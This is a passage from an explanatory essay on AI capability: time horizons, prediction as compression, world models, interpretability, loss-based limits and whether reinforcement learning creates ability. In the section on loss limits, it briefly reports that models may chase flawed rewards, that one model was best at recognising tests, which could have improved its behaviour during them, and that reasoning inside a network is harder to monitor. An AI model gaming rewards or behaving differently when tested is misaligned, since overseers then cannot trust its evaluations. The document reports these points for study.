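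The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, which often come from a few successful attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical people by as much as individuals differ from each other.

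Multiplying human time by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also makes the 14-minute figure above unreliable, since it falls in the range where difficulty barely changes with length.

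Models have long time horizons mainly on tasks with a checkable answer. METR's November update added some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble a senior researcher's daily work, so they matter for a definition that covers most valuable work. OpenAI has found the same gap in its own data, according to Faisal. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, whereas success at choosing a research direction is ill-defined and slow to confirm.

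### Benchmarks that imitate jobs

Companies now report results on benchmarks that imitate jobs more closely. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 18.1%. The gap between Astra and Sol was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of computer use, with 59.3% for Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for Sol. The best system in each comparison still failed on a large share of the work. OpenAI reported the highest score at any reasoning setting and ran its own models in its research environment, so users may see somewhat different results.

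A system that can do half of all tasks can't necessarily do half of all jobs, because most jobs consist of many tasks that depend on each other. If a project needs five steps in a row, a system that does each step correctly 80% of the time will finish the project only 33% of the time, assuming nobody corrects its mistakes. The system can still be very useful if a person corrects its mistakes, but then it isn't "highly autonomous".

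### Three hard cases

A person with severe amnesia may reason, talk and calculate as well as ever but be unable to form lasting new memories. Their Hendrycks score could be as high as 90%, but their geometric mean would be zero. The Hendrycks score seems to be a better measure of their intelligence, while the geometric mean seems to better reflect their chances of holding down most jobs. DeepMind's profile is the most informative of the three because it would show the severe memory deficit and let readers decide what it implies.

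A system might beat experts in every field but be unable to keep what it learned yesterday. It could still translate contracts or check proofs, because each of those jobs can be done without remembering earlier ones. It would struggle to manage a client relationship for a year unless its notes were very good. Under the charter, it would be AGI if jobs that don't need long-term memory made up most of the economy's valuable work. Under Levels of AGI, the answer is unclear, because Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills but don't specify how long the learning has to last. GPT-6 Astra can learn a game within a session. If that is enough, its lack of long-term memory doesn't disqualify it. If the skill has to last until the next day, it meets the requirement only if its notes count as part of the system.

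The last case is a job that needs hands. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill because they want to measure the mind rather than its tools, and a surgeon who loses the use of both hands is no less intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition restricted to cognitive tasks isn't really general. DeepMind's list includes movement under "generation". OpenAI's charter covers physical work, but it requires only "most" valuable work, so a system could qualify without doing any physical work. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, given that it closed its robotics division in 2021. Leaving out physical skill is reasonable when defining intelligence but a mistake when forecasting unemployment, because a plumber would still have most of the job if a machine could diagnose a leak but not fix it.

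## Why learning to predict can produce broad ability

Language models are much broader than earlier AI systems by any of these definitions, yet most of their training consists of predicting the next token. It isn't obvious why that should teach a system to add numbers or plan a trip. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Text depends on the people, facts and processes that produce it.
2. A model that represents those people, facts and processes predicts text better than one that only tracks which words go together.
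3. Training a large enough network on enough text finds such representations.
4. The network can then use them for tasks that its training didn't include.

Hardly anyone disputes that text depends on the world. The rest is contested.

### What prediction rewards

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known example in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A model reads a detective novel up to the point on the last page where the detective is about to name the murderer. The next token is the name, and to predict it well, the model needs to have followed the plot and weighed the clues.

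Working out who committed the murder in a detective novel improves a model's predictions only slightly, though. If there are eight suspects and the model has no idea who did it, it gives each name a probability of 1/8, and its loss on the murderer's name is 3 bits. A model that has solved the case has almost no loss on the name. A novel might have 100,000 tokens with an average loss of 3 bits each, so solving the murder lowers the total loss by only 0.001%. A model would get part of that reduction without any deduction if it gave the least suspicious character a higher probability.

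Training tends to pick up grammar, common facts and the habits of a genre before deduction, because they help to predict far more tokens. Learning deduction can still reduce the loss, since the skill needed to solve a murder in a detective story also helps to predict court judgments and mathematical proofs. But that reduction comes late in training and is small, so a slight drop in loss can reflect a large gain in ability.

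### Prediction and compression

Prediction and compression are the same task. If a model gives a token probability p, software can use the model to store that token in about −log₂ p bits, which is also the token's training loss measured in bits.

Arithmetic coding is the standard way to compress text using a model's predictions. The software divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A token with a probability of 1/2 might get the part from 0 to 1/2. The software then divides that part among the possible second tokens in the same way, and one with a probability of 1/4 might get the part from 1/8 to 1/4. Every number in that part begins with 0.001 in binary, so the three bits 001 store both tokens. To recover the text, another computer runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way, and checks which part the stored number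 falls in at each step. A token with probability p ideally takes log₂(1/p) bits, and the finished file is at most a bit or two longer than the sum of these lengths.

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding a symbol makes a compressed file k bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that symbol a probability of 2^(−k). Any compressor can therefore generate data, and Solomonoff's ideal predictor is also an ideal compressor.

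Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, trained on web pages, books and code. They cut photographs and speech recordings into pieces of 2,048 bytes and used the model's predictions to compress them. Chinchilla reduced the photographs to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%. (The paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%.) PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Breadth of training seems to have mattered, because a small network trained only on Wikipedia shrank Wikipedia text to 17% but more than doubled the size of the photographs.

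These figures leave out the model itself, which anyone decompressing the files would also need. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 GB and the test files only 1 GB, so if the weights are counted, the compressed photographs are 140 times larger than the originals.

This matters because compression is evidence of understanding only when the compressor is small compared with the data, since otherwise it could contain the data. Language models do better on this test when the data is their own training text. Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5,600 GB at four bytes per token, which is 40 times the size of its weights. It can't have stored all that text word for word, although it has room to memorise a great deal.

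Yuzhen Huang and colleagues (2024) compared how well 31 public models compressed text with their average scores on 12 benchmarks. Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher, and the relation was almost linear, with a correlation of about −0.95. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, but as with the g factor, model size and training data could be causing both the better compression and the higher scores.

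### Rules and shortcuts

We can't tell from a low loss how a network achieved it, just as we can't tell whether a child who passes a multiplication test learned the method or memorised the table.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) observed a small network switch from memorising to a general method. They trained it to add on a clock face with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those sums and failed on the rest, but after much more training it got the rest right too. The researchers analysed the network and found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles, a method that works for any sum on the clock. Training penalised large weights, and the general method needed smaller weights than the memorised table.

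So training can find the process behind the data, at least when the process is simple, the data contain no errors and something discourages memorisation. Language is much messier, but scale still reliably lowers the loss. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times as many weights cut the loss by about 16%, given enough data. That trend predicts only the loss, so researchers have to test a network on new problems or look inside it to find out what it has learned.

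### Learning from the prompt

A trained model can pick up a new task from the text in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. This ability became famous in 2020 with GPT-3, which could read a few English words with their French translations and then translate the next word in the list.

Training on prediction develops this skill without a separate stage designed for it, because documents have patterns of their own. Suppose a list begins "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima". It could be a list of capitals or of largest cities. If a model gives these equal odds, then after "Turkey:" it gives Ankara and Istanbul a probability of 1/2 each, and its loss is 1 bit whichever appears. If the list continues with Ankara, a model that learns from this will give Brasília a high probability after "Brazil:" and have almost no loss there. A model that ignores it will lose another bit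 there, and again at every later country whose capital isn't its largest city. These differences in loss add up over trillions of tokens.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) identified part of the mechanism behind in-context learning. Some components of a network, which they called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the predicted probability of the token that followed it. Induction heads form early in training, at the same time as the model's in-context learning abruptly improves.

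In-context learning also explains the odd result with photographs. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla compressed the data better as it worked through each 2,048-byte piece. It was adapting to the statistics of pictures while its weights stayed fixed. GPT-6 Astra does something far more sophisticated when it works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, though much of that ability probably comes from reinforcement learning.

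### Othello, taxis and planets

Games and simulations provide a clearer test of whether a predictor learns the process that produced its data, because researchers know exactly what that process is.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, written as plain tokens, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network still did almost as well, so memorised games can't explain its accuracy.

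They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the main network's internal activity. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, against 26% for the same method on an untrained network. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so they also altered the internal activity to "flip" a disc. The network's predictions changed to the moves legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues later showed that a much simpler probe works if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

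This is good evidence of a world model, an internal representation of how something works that supports predictions about unseen cases. Later work on the same network found that this world model is messier than the term suggests. The network computes the board using many local rules, such as which discs to flip when a particular move is made in a particular arrangement.

A network can also predict well with an incoherent model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained one on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The turns it predicted were nearly always legal. But the street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. Closing 1% of the streets reduced its success rate at finding routes from nearly 100% to 67%.

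In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits, which it learned to predict almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, a task that should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's law. Its answers were wrong, and when the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they got a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems.

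This is the best evidence against quickly inferring understanding from prediction, but it doesn't show that predictors can't learn physical laws. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and a network that only has to extend orbits needs only a description like Kepler's. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) changed how the network received positions and restricted it to the most recent ones, so that it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit. The network then developed internal quantities that corresponded to forces.

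Training to predict favors any representation that is good enough for the data. No shortcut predicts Othello moves as well as tracking the board does, but a shortcut does work for orbits. Shortcuts work less well on text from the whole internet than on either, since the same law of gravity affects passages about moons, bridges and dropped plates. But a network won't necessarily connect those passages. When Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models examples of the forces, the models also failed to produce the right law, although it must have appeared many times in their training data.

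### Inside a language model

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) used simple probes to recover the rough latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of events, from the internal activity of Llama 2, an open language model. Nobody gave the model a map, but a representation of the locations of places apparently helped it predict text about them.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced steps of reasoning inside a model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal features representing Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". So the model had combined two facts rather than recalling a sentence about Dallas and Austin.

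The model also planned. When asked for a rhyming couplet, it represented candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". The model outputs one word at a time, but saying that it only predicts the next word is quite misleading about its computation, which also represented words it might use later.

In the same work, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by using one pathway to estimate the size of the sum and another to get the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done this, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. The researchers said their tools gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model had also gone through more training after pretraining, so these results can't show that prediction alone produced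 the mechanisms.

### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because meaning connects words to something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts off one of the islanders and answers in their place, which works for small talk. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't offer anything useful, because it has encountered only the messages and never bears or sticks.

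"Climbing towards NLU" argues that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, and reports that GPT-2 replied with nonsense to a plea for help from someone chased by a bear and armed only with sticks. Current models would give sensible advice, but this is weaker evidence against the paper's argument than it seems, because their training text contains plenty about bears and sticks.

A better reply is that text preserves much of the structure of the world, so a learner may need only a few hints to connect words to the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 a few examples of what words like "left" meant in a simple grid written as text. The largest version could then apply related words that weren't in the examples, even in some rotated grids. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) add that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. People blind from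 birth, for instance, learn a lot about colour from conversation. Many current models also train on images, so the original argument doesn't cover them.

Whether the octopus really *means* anything is a question for philosophers of language. If general intelligence is defined as competence, the answer matters only if it affects what the octopus can do.

The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which described a language model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data by probability, without reference to meaning. That description fits a model reciting a memorised passage, but not the Othello network, which handled openings it had never seen. It also doesn't fit a model that reliably adds eight-digit numbers. There are about 8 quadrillion ordered pairs of such numbers, vastly more than the tokens in a training set, so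 the model can't be looking up the sums.

### When the right answer is improbable

Tom McCoy and colleagues (2023) made a more testable criticism in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that if training on prediction shapes a model, the model should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one.

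Favouring plausible sentences isn't pure parroting either, because it makes a model that decodes letters unreliably more accurate on ordinary messages. A reader does much the same when guessing a smudged word. The habit causes errors when the correct answer is unusual, which will happen more often on unfamiliar problems.

Writing out the working reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Akshara Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 26% to 70%, depending on how probable the answer was. That year, McCoy and colleagues retested the effect on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 92% on the most probable messages and 47% on the least probable. Its lower score was close to GPT-4's best in the original test. Those models are now two years old, and later reinforcement learning on checkable answers has probably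 reduced the effect further, because it rewards the correct answer however improbable the text.

### Prediction loss as a yardstick

If predicting well produces broad ability, prediction loss might measure that ability. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed using prediction loss to compare AI companies and inform shared safety standards. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. The suggested measure, according to Constantin, is perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

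Loss has advantages over benchmarks because it has no 100% ceiling, it covers abilities nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. It has also tracked some large changes in ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91, says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

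Models may be close to that range. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, a successor would reach 0.70 in under three months.

Even when the loss curve is smooth, the abilities of a model at a given point on it, such as 0.70, can come as a surprise. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

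Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's losses. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit. The figures below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his post. Capability is the score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As before, only losses from the same company are comparable.

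| Model | Prediction loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

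Lower loss clearly goes with higher capability over several years, but the relation is weak over shorter periods. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 each scored nearly 5 points higher than the model before, but loss fell by 0.002 for Fable 5.1 and 0.011 for Fable 5.2.

Training after the prediction stage explains much of this. thezvi points out that, except for GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later training. If Ivanov's estimate for open models held for all models, capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

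Kaplan next objects that companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Customers pay for the finished model, not for its loss. A company could change how it ends pretraining, or add a second training objective, and still get an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Hiding ability from a capability index is harder, because the company has to either release a worse product or lie about the results.

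A cap on loss might also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because flaws in the rewards can teach models to chase scores. He compared four Claude models given the same later training. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, which could have improved its behaviour during them.

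OpenAI reasonably counters that as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and that reasoning inside the network is harder for people to monitor. Loss may therefore be a better guide to what a model can do without written reasoning than to what it can do overall. Kaplan accepts the monitoring risk but expects monitoring models to improve as well. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores measured after reinforcement learning, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

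## Whether a model trained to predict can surpass its data

A model trained to imitate people may still be able to do better than they do. The argument against this is that a perfect copy of a teacher would include the teacher's mistakes, so language models, which learn mostly from human text, should level off somewhere near our ability. But the text comes from many people who make different mistakes, and developers don't have to use a model in the way that imitates those people most faithfully.

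### Averaging away mistakes

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

With 101 such experts, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

A model trained to predict the experts' answers learns how common each answer is. If two experts say yes and one says no, it gives "yes" a probability of 2/3. Sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, reproduces the experts' mistakes too, so the answers are right 60% of the time, like each expert's. Sampling at a temperature near zero almost always picks the most probable answer, which is the majority's, so accuracy rises to 64.8% with no change to the model. But if each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right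 just 35.2% of the time, and if the experts all make the same mistakes, taking the majority's answer doesn't affect accuracy.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models to predict the written moves of online games, without giving them the board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, a second from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 points above the best players it learned from, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score about 95%.

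The third model did not surpass the players it was trained on. The researchers think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual blunders to average away. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves in common positions, but they didn't test this explanation directly. They also proved that, in an idealised setting with equally weighted experts, a perfect imitator sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best expert. Beating the best expert in that setting therefore requires a lower temperature, which helps only if good moves are more probable than any particular blunder.

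Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. That seems right, since a move that nobody in the data would play can't win a vote. But their proofs also cover experts with different specialities. If one player knows openings and guesses in endgames, and another does the reverse, a model that learns from both can beat either. This case probably matters more for language models, because no person knows medicine, contract law and Finnish grammar as well as the specialists whose writing the models learn from.

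Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is a list of large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. The writer could have started with the primes and multiplied them, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factorise it. No model is likely to learn to do this for very large numbers, but the example shows that predicting a text accurately can require abilities its writer lacked.

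### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun argues that language models are doomed because they generate text one token at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his formula for the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Here e is the chance that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. Better training lowers e, but long enough answers still almost always go wrong. If e is 0.01%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 90% of the time, but one of 100,000 tokens almost never is.

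The algebra in LeCun's error-compounding argument is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out, so the argument depends on whether real systems fit its assumptions. It assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

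METR's time horizons fit a constant error rate badly. Given Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, a constant error rate would put its 80% horizon at about 4 hours 40 minutes, more than four times the actual figure. More plausibly, some short tasks are beyond the model and some long ones are well within its ability, so length alone predicts failure less well than it would if the error rate were constant.

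The assumption that errors are permanent is worse, because a model can write a wrong line, notice it and replace it. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checking, it finishes correctly 35% of the time. Now suppose it checks each step, catches nine errors in ten, never rejects a correct step, and tries again whenever it finds an error. An accepted step is then right with this probability:

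0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01) = 98.9%

All ten steps are right about 90% of the time. With a perfect checker, such as software that verifies formal proofs, mistakes only waste time.

The errors that the check misses still compound. Over 100 steps, the same system succeeds only 33% of the time. LeCun's argument therefore still largely applies to long projects in which a system can't easily tell whether a step was right.

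Models also don't automatically learn to notice their mistakes. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning did not reliably teach models to recognise and correct failed attempts to find something in an image. Training that made the models try again after a failure strengthened this behaviour.

### A planning task that prediction fails to teach

LeCun's formula is about how a model produces text, and it assumes that training has already made the model accurate at each step. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) show that training can also fail to produce that accuracy.

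When a model generates text, its input includes its own earlier output. In training, its input is always the real text so far, even if it would have guessed wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training efficient, but it also shows the model most of the answer while it is learning to produce it.

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's task, several separate paths lead out from a central starting point on a map. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the starting point, and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path from start to goal. The easy method is to trace the links backwards from the goal, since only one path ends there.

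The models learned up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random, choosing correctly about half the time with two paths and about a fifth of the time with five. This happened with transformers, the usual design for language models, and with a rival design called Mamba.

Teacher forcing explains the failure. Once the model is given the first point after the start, it can predict each later point by following the link from the current one. It learns this shortcut quickly, so only the first point still requires planning, and to predict it the model has to discover the whole backward search at once. If the search has five steps and the model could try ten operations at each, there are 100,000 combinations, and the model gets no partial credit for getting four steps right. When the researchers gave the trained models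 a random first point, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

The same models could learn the task when they wrote the path backwards, from goal to start. Writing it backwards is still next-token prediction, so the failure depends on the order in which the text presents the solution. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) solved longer versions of the task with ordinary training by inserting a later part of the path into the text as a subgoal. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) solved the task with an objective that doesn't always have the model predict tokens from left to right.

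A reasoning model could avoid the trap by working backwards in its notes before it answers. But human text often leaves out such notes (a published proof rarely records the search that led to it), so the trap is probably relevant to training on ordinary text. The trap doesn't prevent all planning, since Claude 3.5 Haiku chose rhymes before writing the lines that ended in them.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four methods on a similar task with ten paths. The base model never found a correct path, so none of the methods earned a reward or learned anything. When the base model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods solved the task.

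### What many attempts measure

Reinforcement learning has no built-in human ceiling, because it rewards succeeding at a task rather than imitating people. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. It was rewarded steadily because even games between bad players often have a winner. On a hard mathematics problem, a model may fail every attempt and get no reward to learn from.

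The most common reinforcement learning method for language models compares a group of attempts at the same problem, perhaps eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less so. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if all the attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the reward provides no training signal for that problem. This raises the suspicion that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the base model already has.

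Researchers test this suspicion with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 90%, the model becomes far more useful, but its pass@256 hardly changes.

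Pass@256 can even fall while single-attempt accuracy rises. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving one problem and a 2% chance of solving another, and reinforcement learning changes these to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Pass@k with a large k therefore estimates which problems a model can solve given enough attempts. It is a poor measure of how useful the model is, since someone still has to pick out the right answer. It can also count lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A model can also fail 256 times on a problem it could solve with more attempts. If its chance of success were 1 in 1,000 per attempt, this would happen 77% of the time.

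### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On one year's AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

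Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to very hard AIME problems that it had occasionally solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern also held for code, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what the model could solve.

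ProRL (2025), from Nvidia, is the best-known opposing result. It trained a small model on a wide mix of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, and reported that the model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

Both results could be right if training teaches a model to solve some problems but makes it unable to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable. Much of the loss came from training too long. On two hard benchmarks, continuing from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

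Chen and colleagues then designed a method that concentrates on problems the model hasn't yet solved and penalises wrong attempts even when every attempt fails. It prevented the losses, but the gains in reach were small. Pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks and ten points higher on the 2025 AIME, a difference of only three questions.

Another possible cause is the training that usually comes between prediction and reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at different stages. On school arithmetic problems, applying it directly to the base model improved scores with both one attempt and 32. When they first trained the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised the score with one attempt but lowered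 it with 32. This intermediate training can't fully explain the 2025 results, because Yue and colleagues also started from base models in mathematics, though they allowed many more attempts.

The clearest evidence comes from toy tasks, where researchers know exactly what a model has learned. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. The models could do each operation almost perfectly but had never combined them. Qu then gave some of them 100 or 300 examples of combinations before reinforcement learning.

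| Model | Examples of combinations | One attempt, before → after | 64 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |

Qwen had the component skills but never combined them correctly, so training had no correct answers to reward. After 100 examples it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made it more reliable and enabled it to solve problems it could not solve before. Gemma is probably not an exception, because a few early successes seem to have been enough for it to improve. Its logs showed that before reinforcement learning began, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

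This may also explain a conflict between earlier experiments. Qu reports that Yuan and colleagues (2025) found reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they had learned separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement unless the models had already seen some combinations. Both results make sense if the outcome depends on whether a model sometimes reaches a complete solution by chance.

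Reinforcement learning can start from successes on easier problems than the ones a model eventually solves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models occasionally solved, also improved pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved before. Reinforcement learning on problems they could already solve made them more reliable at those problems but did not help them solve harder ones.

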